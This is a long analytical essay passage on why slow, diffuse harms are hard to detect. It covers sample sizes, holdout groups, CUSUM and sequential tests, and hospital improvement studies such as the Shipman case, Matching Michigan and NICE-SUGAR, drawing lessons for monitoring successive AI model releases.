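The rule of three is for harms that do not happen without the exposure. If none of 1,250 patients given a drug had liver problems, the rule would put the risk below 2.4 in 1,000. But *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of an inhaled painkiller, could not rely on the rule, because 16 liver problems were expected in a group of that size even without the drug. The study therefore had to add patients who received other treatments and compare the two groups.

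How large such a comparison has to be depends on the two rates, p₁ and p₂, that the researchers want to tell apart. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 means that if the system has no effect, the researchers will wrongly report a difference 5 per cent of the time. The 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference if it is real.

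Suppose 1.0 per cent of people develop some problem in a given period and an AI system raises this to 1.1 per cent. The formula gives a required size of about 163,000 people for each group. Researchers would then expect 1,630 cases without the system and 1,793 with it, a difference of 163. Chance alone typically moves the difference by about 58 in either direction, so 163 is large enough to stand out, but not by much. A hospital ward that discharges 1,500 patients a year would take more than 200 years to fill both groups.

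The harm is hard to detect because the problem is already common. If it never occurred otherwise, 3,000 people would probably be enough to reveal that the system harms one extra person in 1,000. With the existing background rate, the researchers need 326,000 in total. The number also grows with the square of the precision they want, so detecting a rise half as large, to 1.05 per cent, takes about 637,000 people in each group. A rise of a tenth of a percentage point is still serious in a widely used system, since it means 100,000 extra cases among 100 million users.

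### Slow harm and the succession of releases

Latency remains a problem even when the sample is large enough. If a harm takes a year to appear and the developer releases a new version every six weeks, eight or nine newer versions will have come out by then.

Suppose a problem becomes more common among users in January. The version released the previous January may have caused it after a year's delay, the July version after six months, or the December version within weeks. The cause may also be a recession, a bad winter or another change that would have happened without any AI, which improvement researchers call a secular trend. If all users switched versions on the same dates, each of these explanations can fit the same increase. Data from more users would measure the increase more precisely but would not identify its cause.

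The developer can address this problem by keeping a randomly chosen holdout group on an old version. These people live through the same winter and the same recession as everyone else, so a difference between them and the other users probably comes from the newer versions. But one holdout group can show only that something in the last nine releases did harm. To find out which release it was, the developer would have to keep a random group on each version and compare every group with the next. For the rise from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, that means ten groups of 163,000, or about 1.6 million people, some of whom would have to stay on an outdated model for more than a year.

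Few users would want to stay on the old version, and if it has known faults, asking them to could be wrong. A holdout group also fails as a comparison when the harm reaches people who do not use the new version. If AI makes it harder for junior translators to find work, those in the holdout group are affected too.

Comparing each release only with the one before it can also let small losses add up. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, the gradual decline that can result when each new treatment may be slightly worse than the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied the problem for a manufacturer that keeps updating a diagnostic program, where each update has to be about as good as an earlier version. In the simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval rules. Feng and colleagues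 controlled it by testing each candidate against earlier approved versions and limiting the errors allowed over the whole series of tests, and they could still approve most real improvements.

The sample-size formula shows why the decline is easy to miss. Suppose a problem's rate starts at 1.0 per cent and rises by 0.02 percentage points with each release. With 163,000 people in each group, a comparison with the previous version will miss the increase more than nine times in ten. After nine releases the rate is 1.18 per cent, and a comparison of the same size with the original version would almost certainly detect the increase, if some people still use the original.

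### The cost of delay

A simple model gives a rough idea of what delay costs:

people harmed before correction = people newly exposed per week × excess risk × weeks of delay

If 10 million people start using a system each week and it harms 1 in 100,000 of them, each week of latency, detection or repair means another 100 people harmed.

| Harm and response | Newly exposed per week | Latency + detection + repair | People harmed |
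|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate harm | 10 million | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 weeks | 200 |
| Harm after a year | 10 million | 52 + 8 + 2 = 62 weeks | 6,200 |
| Harm after a year, faster response | 10 million | 52 + 1 + 1 = 54 weeks | 5,400 |
| Harm after a year, smaller release | 100,000 | 52 + 8 + 2 = 62 weeks | 62 |

A fast loop helps a great deal with immediate harm, where waiting one more week raises the total by half, but much less with slow harm. When the first cases appear after a year, 5,200 people who will be harmed have already used the system, and a developer that detects and repairs the fault in two weeks instead of ten prevents only 800 of the 6,200 cases. Releasing to fewer people prevents nearly all of them, but the developer has to keep the release small for longer than the harm takes to appear, so a three-week staged launch gives no protection against a harm that takes a year.

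The model is simple, and some of its assumptions favor the developer. One is that each user is at risk only at first use. If the harm instead builds up with continued use, existing users add to the total every week. Another is that the developer detects the harm after a fixed time, but it may never detect a small rise in a common problem.

### Control charts and sequential tests

The sample-size formula is meant for a study that ends on a fixed date. A hospital or an AI company that watches its results as they come in needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The simplest rule, from Shewhart's control chart, is to investigate any point more than three standard deviations from the average.

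Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001), who drew such charts for British hospitals and doctors, warn that people who monitor results can mistakenly hunt for a particular cause when there is only ordinary variation, or dismiss a particular cause as ordinary variation. Narrower limits make the first mistake more likely and the second less likely.

With limits set three standard deviations from the average, a stable process whose results follow a bell curve goes above the upper limit about once in 740 points. Limits this wide keep false alarms rare, but they make the chart slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, about one point in 44 will go above the upper limit. With monthly figures, the average wait for such a point is more than three and a half years.

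A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is quicker because it adds up weak evidence. In the version that Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) describe in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, z is the number of standard deviations by which the latest result exceeds what the monitors expected, and δ is the size of change they want to catch:

new total = old total + δ × (z − δ/2), or zero if that is negative

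England's healthcare regulator set δ at 2, so each result adds twice the amount by which z exceeds 1 to the running total. Common thresholds for the total are 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm. Suppose a hospital's death rate is 1.5, 1.8, 1.6 and 2.0 standard deviations too high in four successive quarters. None of these would cross a line at three standard deviations, but the total goes from 1.0 to 2.6, 3.8 and 5.8, triggering an alert in the third quarter and an alarm in the fourth. The total never falls below zero, so a hospital can't build up credit in good years that would hide a later decline.

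The sequential probability ratio test, which statisticians developed for munitions factories in the Second World War, also adds up evidence case by case. It compares two explanations, such as a normal death rate and one in which the odds of death have doubled, and stops when the total clearly favours one of them. Monitors can adjust the score for each patient's risk, so that a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients doesn't look like a bad surgeon. Under the scoring rule in *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, a death adds 0.60 to the case for doubled odds if the patient had a 10 per cent chance of dying, but only 0.29 if the patient had a 50 per cent chance.

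These methods matter because checking an ordinary test repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in 2000 after a run of deaths. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied seven tests to all 371 operations in the programme. An ordinary 5 per cent test had a false alarm rate of 17 per cent when checked throughout the series, and would be certain to give a false alarm if checked for ever. At the end of the series, three of the tests indicated too many deaths and four did not. The hospital could not settle the matter by picking one afterwards, because nobody can calculate the false alarm rate of a test chosen in response to bad results. An AI company has the same problem if it notices a worrying cluster of complaints and then looks for a suitable test.

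Newer methods let monitors check as often as they like. They work like a gambler who starts with £1 and bets at fair odds against the claim that nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20, so a monitor who raises the alarm at £20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, however often they check. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) proposes such methods for systems whose true results arrive late. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses past data to learn which changes to bet on, so monitors do not have to specify a single measure in advance. This should help detect failures that nobody predicted, as long as they leave some trace in the data.

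### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals show how much earlier such tests might have raised an alarm. Between 1984 and 1995, too many babies died after heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered patients for more than two decades before police arrested him in 1998.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues ran the sequential test on the records of both in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003). For Bristol, the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register had been published, because estimating how many deaths to expect there required the register's data on deaths at other hospitals. Mohammed and colleagues found a similar pattern using control charts. Bristol was inside the limits in 1984–87 and 1988–90, and outside them from 1991 to March 1995. By their account, outside authorities did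 not act until 1998.

The same sequential test could have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on which data the analysts used and whom they compared him with.

Even the earlier date was possible only in theory. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) point out in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that nobody had the death rates of individual family doctors at the time, and researchers who later tried to assemble them could go back only to 1993. An alarm at the end of 1985 would have saved most of the people Shipman went on to murder, but it would still have come after many deaths, because a test that counts deaths cannot detect a problem until enough people have died. The woman he killed in January 1986 was the 65th of his 260 confirmed or probable victims.

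The number of observations needed to detect a problem depends on how far they stand out from normal. According to Plus's *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, Shipman had about 10 more deaths a year than expected in the early 1990s, or 1.7 standard deviations above normal. By 1998 the excess was nearly 40, or 6.6 standard deviations. At the lower rate, his yearly count would usually have stayed within Shewhart's limits. A CUSUM with the regulator's settings would have risen by about 1.4 a year and typically reached the alert level in the third year, after about 30 murders.

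### False alarms

A test that flags Shipman also flags doctors who have done nothing wrong. Spiegelhalter and Best report a trial of CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors for the years 1993 to 1999. Twelve crossed the alarm threshold. One was Shipman, and the other eleven had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. If the same share of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales had crossed it, investigators would have had more than 300 doctors to look into.

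False alarms also increase with the number of measures. A developer that checks 500 measures every week at the usual 5 per cent level should expect 25 false alarms a week, and its staff will soon learn to ignore them. It can cut false alarms to about one every twenty weeks by using the much stricter 0.01 per cent level, but it then needs about 465,000 people in each group, instead of 163,000, to detect the rise from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent.

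England's regulator had this problem on an extreme scale because it monitored around 200,000 series of death rates. With that many, false alarms are unavoidable, so Spiegelhalter and colleagues tried to limit the share of alarms that were false. They found that keeping that share below 10 per cent usually required a threshold of about 1 in 1,000. After the regulator had merged some of the smaller series, the system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. In the year to July 2008, staff pursued 42 of 85 alerts with the hospital concerned. They set others aside because the hospital had recorded its data differently or treated sicker patients. A difference too large to be explained by chance may still have nothing to do with bad care, so someone with the time and knowledge has to find out what caused each alarm.

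### The argument from scale

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that these limits come from small samples. Hospitals struggle to find 326,000 patients, but a company with a billion users would need only about one in 3,000 of them to get a sample that size.

This is a good answer for many harms. If such a company randomly assigns 10 million users to each of two versions, it can detect a rise in the rate of some problem from 1.0 to about 1.0125 per cent. No hospital could run an experiment that sensitive. For harms that appear quickly and are visible in the conversation, such as dangerous instructions or false medical claims, a large AI company may be better placed to learn from use than medicine has ever been.

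But even a billion users are too few to detect some harms. Suppose a system causes 1 extra case per 100,000 users of a problem that already affects 1 per cent of people. Researchers would need about 1.55 billion people in each group to detect the increase. Among a billion users, the system would harm 10,000 people, and comparing overall rates could not reliably reveal it.

Having many users also doesn't give the company an outcome to measure, because each transcript ends with the conversation. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that even in medicine, the true outcomes needed to check an AI system are often late, expensive or impossible to get. The company could survey its users, but those who have been harmed may have left or may not reply. *Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example. If 99 per cent of a city's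 people answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary there is at least rare, but if only 10 per cent answer, that conclusion is much less certain.

The company also needs a comparison group for its users. If almost everyone uses AI, the few who do not are probably older, poorer or more suspicious of technology, and may differ in health and work for those reasons. A larger sample does not correct this. Suppose users have a rate of 1.1 per cent and non-users 1.0 per cent only because of their ages. With 100 million people in each group, the difference would be about 70 times what chance typically produces, and the company would be almost certain, wrongly, that AI use had caused it. A random holdout group avoids this error, but the company has to set it up before the release.

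Scale also means that a harm reaches more people before the company can respond. If a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users, a company will probably have seen it by the time it has added 300,000 users. A company that adds 10 million users a week reaches that number in about five hours, while one that adds 100,000 a week takes three weeks. By that point each has harmed about three people. If both then need two weeks to respond, the smaller company harms another two people and the larger one another 200.

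## Reviews and trials of hospital improvement programmes

Hospitals have far smaller numbers to work with than an AI company, but they have run improvement cycles since the early 1990s, and researchers have reviewed many of them. The researchers checked whether teams run the cycle as its inventors intended, and whether the gains that teams report also appeared in hospitals that had not taken part, with mostly discouraging results.

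### How teams run the cycle

For *Systematic review of the application of the plan–do–study–act method to improve quality* (2013), Taylor, McNicholas and colleagues searched medical databases up to September 2012 and found 73 articles by teams that had used PDSA. Forty-seven gave enough detail to judge how the teams had used it. In 29 of those, the team reported only one cycle, so it did not use what it learned in a second attempt. Only four teams had written down the prediction that Deming's "study" step depends on. Seven had collected data at least monthly, and none had used a control chart to analyse them.

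*Can quality improvement improve the quality of care?* (Knudsen, Laursen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 120 projects published in 2015 and 2016, of which 72 described their cycles adequately. Its criteria were slightly different, but the two sets of counts are close enough to compare.

| | Taylor and colleagues (articles to 2012) | Knudsen and colleagues (2015–16) |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle informed the next | 14 of 47 | 57 of 72 |
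| Data from three or more regular intervals | 15 of 47 | 48 of 72 |
| Started with a small test | 2 of the 14 with linked cycles | 10 of 72 |
| Met every criterion | 2 of 73 | 3 of 72 |

Teams had become much better at linking their cycles and tracking results, but 62 of the 72 later projects changed a whole department, or went straight to full implementation, without first trying the change on a smaller scale.

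Some teams may have run small tests without reporting them. McNicholas, Lennox and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving quality improvement support strategies to improve Plan–Do–Study–Act cycle fidelity*, examined 421 cycles run by 39 front-line teams, whose work they could follow more closely than a journal article allows. The teams' use of the method improved modestly over three yearly rounds of projects but remained poor, so bad reporting is at most part of the explanation.

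In *The problem with Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles*, Reed and Card (2015) blame misuse of the method on its apparent simplicity. Managers hand it to front-line staff who have little training or time and work in a culture of "just get on with it". Some teams never finish the "do" stage. Others go directly from "do" to "act", or collect data that cannot answer their question. Reed and Card list several mistakes that affect safety: teams fail to consider side effects when planning, overlook unexpected events during the test, continue despite severe side effects, or expand a change before they have good evidence for it.

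They still defend PDSA, arguing that people judge it by the wrong standard. A cycle is supposed to produce learning, so a team that discovers early that its goal is unrealistic has used the method well. That is a reasonable defence, but if teams were learning this way, the journals should contain plenty of failures. In Knudsen and colleagues' review, 118 of the 120 projects reported an improvement. Of those, only 32 had set a numerical target and reached it, while 68 had set no target and 18 had missed theirs.

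Teams have little reason to write up a project that had no effect. If half of all projects worked, and teams published their successes fifty times as often as their failures, 98 per cent of published projects would be successes, the same share that Knudsen and colleagues found. OpenAI's account of the long-running model that it paused, corrected and restored is weak evidence for the same reason. It describes one cycle that ended well, and OpenAI both ran the cycle and wrote the account.

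Randomised trials have produced less favourable results. *Organizational interventions to implement improvements in patient care*, a review of earlier reviews, describes one that covered 55 studies of continuous quality improvement, the broader family of methods to which PDSA belongs. Only three of the studies were randomised, and none of those found a benefit. In *The effectiveness of continuous quality improvement for developing professional practice*, Hill, Stephani and colleagues (2020) found 28 trials, fewer than half of which showed any effect. Any benefit was usually in what staff did rather than how patients fared. Hill and colleagues judged all 28 trials to be at risk of bias.

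### Learning health systems and patient outcomes

Learning health systems are meant to avoid these problems by making measurement permanent, but researchers have done more to describe them than to test whether patients do better. Ellis, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Charting progress in learning health systems*, reviewed five years of definitions, models and frameworks. *Tools and frameworks for evaluating the implementation of learning health systems* covers ways to judge whether an organisation has put the idea into practice, but an organisation could score well on these without improving its patients' health.

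The evidence on outcomes comes from studies of particular parts of the system. One part is feedback from patients about their own health, such as their pain after a knee replacement. *Quality improvements of healthcare trajectories by learning from aggregated patient-reported outcomes* reviews 13 studies in which hospitals and clinicians tried to learn from this feedback. Only five measured whether patients' outcomes improved. Four of these, including both randomised trials, found little or no effect. The fifth found better knee scores after a PDSA cycle, but it was not randomised.

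A trial on 33 wards in five British hospitals came closer to what an AI developer does when it collects complaints and acts on them. In *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?*, patients on some wards answered questions about safety and reported incidents, and staff then met to plan changes. Every ward stayed in the trial and 86 per cent of the patients took part. After a year the researchers found no significant effect on either main measure, the share of patients who came to no harm or patients' own ratings of safety. The wards that followed the plan most closely improved the most. The plan may work when staff follow it, or well-run wards may be better both at following plans and at improving without them.

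### Infections that were falling anyway

The best-known success in hospital improvement concerns central venous catheters, tubes that doctors insert into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube and cause an infection. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) cite estimates that these infections occurred 80,000 times a year in American intensive care units and killed up to 28,000 patients.

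Their Keystone project, which began in Michigan in 2003, promoted five precautions: washing hands, covering the patient and wearing sterile clothing, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Staff used a checklist and kept the supplies together on a cart. Except in emergencies, they stopped any colleague who skipped a step. Each team regularly received its own infection figures. Across 103 units, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 within 18 months. Within three months, at least half the units were recording no infections.

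The study had no control group. Pronovost and colleagues wrote that they could not randomise because every team wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date. Forty units began too early to collect baseline figures, and eight others reported none. The result did not depend on those gaps, since the 53 units with continuous records showed a similar or larger fall. But complete records from participating units cannot show what would have happened without the project.

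*‘Matching Michigan’*, by Bion, Richardson and colleagues, evaluated England's attempt to copy Keystone. Nearly all of England's intensive care units joined the programme, in four groups that started at different times, so the researchers could compare units using the new methods with units still waiting to start. In adult units the infection rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 over 20 months, almost exactly what Michigan had achieved. From those two figures alone, a reader would have concluded that the programme worked.

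Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) point out in *Explaining Matching Michigan* that the infection rate was falling just as fast in units still waiting to join the programme. It did not fall faster after staff were trained. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, declined at the same pace. Bion and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement was probably part of a long-term trend towards fewer hospital infections.

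That trend had causes other than the programme. Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. The government had been promoting almost the same precautions since 2007, and reporting some infections had been mandatory for hospitals since 2001. When the programme began, many staff had already heard its advice, and some saw it as another order from above. Of the 17 units, one transformed its practice in response, five stepped up existing efforts and 11 changed little. So the precautions may well have prevented infections across England, even though the programme added little to what hospitals were already doing.

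Later studies have given more support to Keystone itself. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a comparison of 95 hospitals in the project with 364 others nearby, in which deaths in hospital fell more in the Keystone group, although deaths within 30 days did not. They also cite a randomised trial in other hospitals, where the programme reduced infections by more than the general trend. They think the original effect was probably real, but because the 2006 study had no control group, nobody could be confident of this until other researchers had repeated the work.

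The English figures were also weak because units differed widely in how often they took blood samples, and a unit that tests less will find fewer infections even if it has just as many. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes the national surveillance programme that followed, which was designed to make hospitals count infections in the same way.

An AI developer can easily make the mistake that the English comparison exposed. Suppose complaints about a chatbot's medical advice fall by a third in the two months after an update. The update may be responsible, but users may have learned which questions not to ask, newspapers may have warned them, or those who got the worst advice may have left. A holdout group on the old version would show how far complaints would have fallen without the update.

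### The Safer Patients Initiative

The Health Foundation, a British charity, began a broader experiment in 2004. Its Safer Patients Initiative trained hospital staff to run small tests of change and to improve many things at once, including prescribing, hand hygiene and the monitoring of patients who might suddenly get worse. Independent researchers compared the hospitals that took part with others.

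*Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals* evaluated the first phase, with 18 hospitals for comparison. The clearest gain was in how often nurses recorded patients' breathing rate, an early sign of trouble. Between six and twelve hours after admission, the share of patients with a recorded rate rose from 37 to 78 per cent in the participating hospitals and from 40 to 69 per cent in the others. The initiative may therefore have added about 12 percentage points, but most of the improvement would have happened without it. The researchers found no reduction in prescribing errors and no change in the rate at which care harmed patients on medical wards.

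For the second phase, *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals*, by Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, compared nine participating hospitals with nine matched ones. Staff at the participating hospitals began using far more soap and alcohol rub. Two dangerous hospital infections, MRSA and *Clostridium difficile*, fell sharply there, but they fell just as much at the matched hospitals. The share of pneumonia cases in which staff scored severity rose from 2 to 42 per cent at the participating hospitals and from 2 to 21 per cent at the matched ones. With so few cases, chance could explain the gap between the two increases.

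Among the high-risk patients whose notes the researchers reviewed, the death rate fell from 10.3 to 6.1 per cent in the participating hospitals and rose from 17.3 to 21.4 per cent in the others. A divergence this large would occur by chance only about 4 times in 100, but reviewers classed fewer than 8 per cent of the deaths as avoidable, which is too few for better care to have caused it. The 6.1 per cent figure was based on only seven deaths. The researchers had also tested dozens of measures, so one or two false positives were likely.

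Benning and colleagues acknowledge that they might have reached a different conclusion without the control hospitals. They also suggest that the comparison may understate the initiative's effect, because the control hospitals were improving too, as other national campaigns promoted the same changes, and because some benefits may have taken longer to appear. A controlled study measures what a programme adds to whatever else is happening, which can be very little even when the underlying changes are good.

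### Starting after a bad month

Even when there is no trend, regression to the mean can mislead teams, because they tend to start projects when things have been going badly. Suppose a ward averages ten falls a month, with the usual random variation, and begins a prevention project after a month with 16. Even if the project does nothing, the best forecast for the next month is ten, which the team would record as a 38 per cent reduction.

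A programme in Camden, New Jersey, sent nurses and social workers to help people who had been in hospital again and again. In a trial published in 2020, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues randomly assigned 800 of these patients to receive this help or not. Among the helped patients, hospital admissions were 38 percentage points lower in the six months after they enrolled than in the six months before, but admissions fell by about as much among the other patients. Within six months of leaving hospital, 62.3 per cent of the helped patients and 61.7 per cent of the others had been readmitted.

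The programme had chosen people when their need for hospital care was at its highest, and many of them would have needed less afterwards even without the programme. AI developers are also most likely to intervene when problems are at their worst. A company that rushes out a correction after a week with unusually many complaints should expect fewer the next week, even if the correction has no effect.

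### The surgical checklist

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported on a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. At three points in an operation, the team stops and confirms aloud details such as the patient's identity, any allergies and the sponge count. Eight hospitals in eight countries recorded the results of 3,733 operations before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. Britain's health service began introducing the checklist nationally within weeks of the paper's publication.

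Ontario's hospitals adopted surgical safety checklists between 2008 and 2010, many because the province was about to make them publish how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but chance could explain either change.

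Urbach and colleagues also compared results before and after checklists were introduced, without a control group. But their study was larger and included nearly every hospital in the province, whether or not it was keen on checklists. If checklists had nearly halved deaths in Ontario, as they seemed to in the eight hospitals, a study with fewer than a tenth as many operations would probably have detected it. The results don't show that checklists are useless, because they are compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more. A fifth fewer would mean about 140 lives saved in every 100,000 operations.

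The two studies also conflict less than the headlines suggested. In the four richer hospitals of the 2009 study, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Most of the apparent reduction in deaths came from the poorer hospitals, where death rates started higher. Haynes and colleagues also used trained staff to look for complications, whereas the Ontario study relied on administrative records, which miss many of them.

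The surgeon Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety, thought the Ontario hospitals had not really used the checklist. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99 or 100 per cent of operations, which he found hard to believe, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A Norwegian trial published in 2015 supports him to some extent. Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist in random order to surgical departments at two hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. The checklist probably does help where surgical teams take it seriously. Hospitals can easily report using a safety measure that their surgical teams have not adopted, and only an outcome measure will then reveal the problem.

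The Ontario figures also show a possible harm. Recorded cases of deep vein thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot, rose from 0.03 to 0.07 per cent of operations. It is hard to see why a checklist would cause clots. Staff may have looked for them more, or the rise may have been due to chance, since the researchers counted many complications. If the increase was real, it amounted to roughly 40 extra patients across 101 hospitals. Most hospitals would not have had even one extra case, so no surgeon could have noticed the increase. Because Urbach and colleagues had no comparison group, they could not tell whether the checklist caused the extra clots or the slightly lower death rate.

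### Tight glucose control

In these examples, hospitals mostly risked wasting effort on programmes that added little. With tight glucose control, they adopted a treatment that killed people.

Seriously ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those with the highest levels do worst. In 2001 Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium. Nurses gave half the patients enough insulin to keep their blood sugar in the normal range. Of these patients, 4.6 per cent died in intensive care, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who received insulin only when their blood sugar was very high. Professional bodies soon recommended tighter control, and many hospitals ran improvement projects to achieve it.

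The trial was randomised, so a secular trend could not explain its result. Its weakness was its setting, a single unit where most patients had just had heart surgery and doctors gave more intravenous glucose than was usual elsewhere. In 2006 the same group tested the treatment in patients with medical illnesses and found no significant reduction in deaths overall.

NICE-SUGAR produced the opposite result in 2009. The trial included 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals, mainly in Australia, New Zealand and Canada. After 90 days, 27.5 per cent of the patients under tight control had died, against 24.9 per cent of those with a looser target, a difference of one extra death for every 38 patients treated.

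Staff could see when the treatment made blood sugar fall dangerously low, which happened in 6.8 per cent of the tightly controlled patients, compared with 0.5 per cent of the others. The Leuven nurses had seen this too, but they could correct it with glucose within minutes, and the risk seemed acceptable. The extra deaths were harder to detect, because about a quarter of such patients die whatever their blood sugar, and nothing about an individual death pointed to insulin. A unit that treats 400 of these patients a year would expect about 100 deaths with the looser target and about 110 with the tighter one, but chance alone typically moves the yearly count by about nine in either direction.

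The harm also took time to emerge. By day 28, 22.3 per cent of patients under tight control and 20.8 per cent of the others had died, a difference that could still have been due to chance even in a trial of that size. About a third of the deaths occurred after the patient had left intensive care, so the staff who had given the insulin did not see them.

Better PDSA cycles would not have helped a hospital here. A team would have tracked the share of blood sugar readings within the target range, tested changes on a few patients, and watched the share go up. With each successful cycle, more patients would have received the harmful treatment more reliably. A good team would also have worked to reduce low blood sugar, the obvious balancing measure, but that would not have shown whether more patients were dying. PDSA cycles correct departures from a target, so somebody had to compare patients treated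 to that target with patients who were not to find out that the target was wrong.

### Do trials suit complex change?

Donald Berwick, who co-founded the Institute for Healthcare Improvement and did much to bring these methods to hospitals, thought that researchers expected too much of trials. In "The Science of Improvement", published in 2008, he accepted that randomised trials suit drugs and other treatments that stay the same from place to place, but argued that a change to how a hospital works has many parts, depends on leaders and local habits, and is supposed to be altered by staff as they learn. Holding the change fixed for a trial prevents that learning, and averaging the results over many hospitals hides where the change works and why.

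One of Berwick's examples was the rapid response team, a group of experienced staff whom nurses can call when a patient starts to deteriorate. Many American hospitals had reported fewer deaths after creating one. The MERIT trial, published by Ken Hillman and colleagues in 2005, randomised 23 Australian hospitals and found no significant difference in how many patients had a cardiac arrest, died unexpectedly or needed intensive care unexpectedly. The rate was 5.3 per 1,000 patients in the hospitals with teams and 5.9 in the others. Berwick argued that dismissing the teams on that basis meant ignoring a great deal of local knowledge. He wanted researchers to accept a wider range of methods and to reconsider how much evidence people need before they act.

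Andrew Auerbach, Seth Landefeld and Kaveh Shojania took the other side in 2007, in "The Tension between Needing to Improve Care and Knowing How to Do It". They disagreed with reformers who said that patients were dying from poor care and could not wait for trials. Patients also die of cancer and heart disease while researchers test new drugs, they argued, and nobody concludes that doctors should skip the tests. Reformers also could not assume that doing something was better than doing nothing, because changes to care have side effects and use up money and attention that could have gone elsewhere. Tight glucose control was among the measures that worried them, two years before NICE-SUGAR was published.

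Berwick was right that a single average explains little. The control groups in Matching Michigan showed that the programme had added little, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues needed months of observation and interviews to explain why. MERIT also illustrates his point about complexity, because deaths and cardiac arrests fell in both groups of hospitals during the trial, and the hospitals without the new teams already had staff who came to emergencies. But his proposal to rely more on local experience has a problem that appeared in Camden and in the Safer Patients Initiative. The people closest to the work were sincere and well informed, and the improvements they saw were real, but they could not tell how much of the improvement their own work had caused.

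The case for acting without a trial is stronger when a change is cheap, easy to reverse and unlikely to hurt anyone, as with hand washing. It is much weaker for a treatment like intensive insulin, which could do harm that nobody could detect. New versions of an AI model are cheap to distribute and, on the developer's own servers, easy to reverse, which makes Berwick's approach attractive. But whether they can do harm that nobody could detect is in dispute, so a developer cannot assume an answer when deciding how much evidence it needs.

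### Randomising inside the cycle

Much of this dispute is about large trials that take years and forbid any change along the way. NYU Langone's unit, whose quick randomised tests Foley and Horwitz describe, tried to combine randomisation with frequent revision. It took its results from routine records, and when a test ended, staff could revise the practice and randomise again, much as a PDSA team would, but with a control group each time. Leora Horwitz and colleagues reported on the unit's first year in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019.

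Several of the results were disappointing but useful. Staff had been phoning patients after discharge to prevent readmissions, but the calls made no difference to readmissions or to how patients rated their care. Letters reminding patients about overdue preventive care did not work either. But when the unit reworded a computer prompt about helping patients stop smoking, doctors prescribed significantly more medication to help patients quit. The unit got these answers within months, whereas hospitals usually run such practices for years without finding out whether they work.

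Trials at other hospitals have since had similar results. In a trial published in 2020, Maame Yaa Yiadom and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee randomly assigned about 3,000 patients to receive a follow-up call or no call. Within 30 days, 14.9 per cent of those assigned a call were back in hospital, compared with 15.3 per cent of the others. Without such trials, a hospital that started making calls in a year when readmissions fell for other reasons could have credited the calls with the improvement and kept paying nurses to make them.

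Hospitals can also use this approach to check whether a long-standing practice does harm. Doctors have given patients saline, or salt water, by vein for more than a century, but it contains much more chloride than blood, and some suspected that it damages the kidneys. No doctor could have confirmed this by watching individual patients, because very sick patients often have kidney trouble anyway. For almost two years, Vanderbilt's five adult intensive care units alternated each month between saline and fluids closer to blood in composition, which allowed a comparison of 15,802 patients. Matthew Semler and colleagues reported in 2018 that 15.4 per cent of those given saline died, needed dialysis or had lasting kidney damage within 30 days, compared with 14.3 per cent of the others.

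A difference of about one patient in 90 is a diffuse harm, and the hospital looked for it without recruiting patients to a conventional trial. But the result was only just statistically significant. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small, the hospital would have needed about 16,000 patients in each group, twice what it had. Later trials in Brazil, Australia and New Zealand found no clear difference in deaths. Saline probably does a little harm to some patients, but even a large hospital could not settle the question alone in two years.

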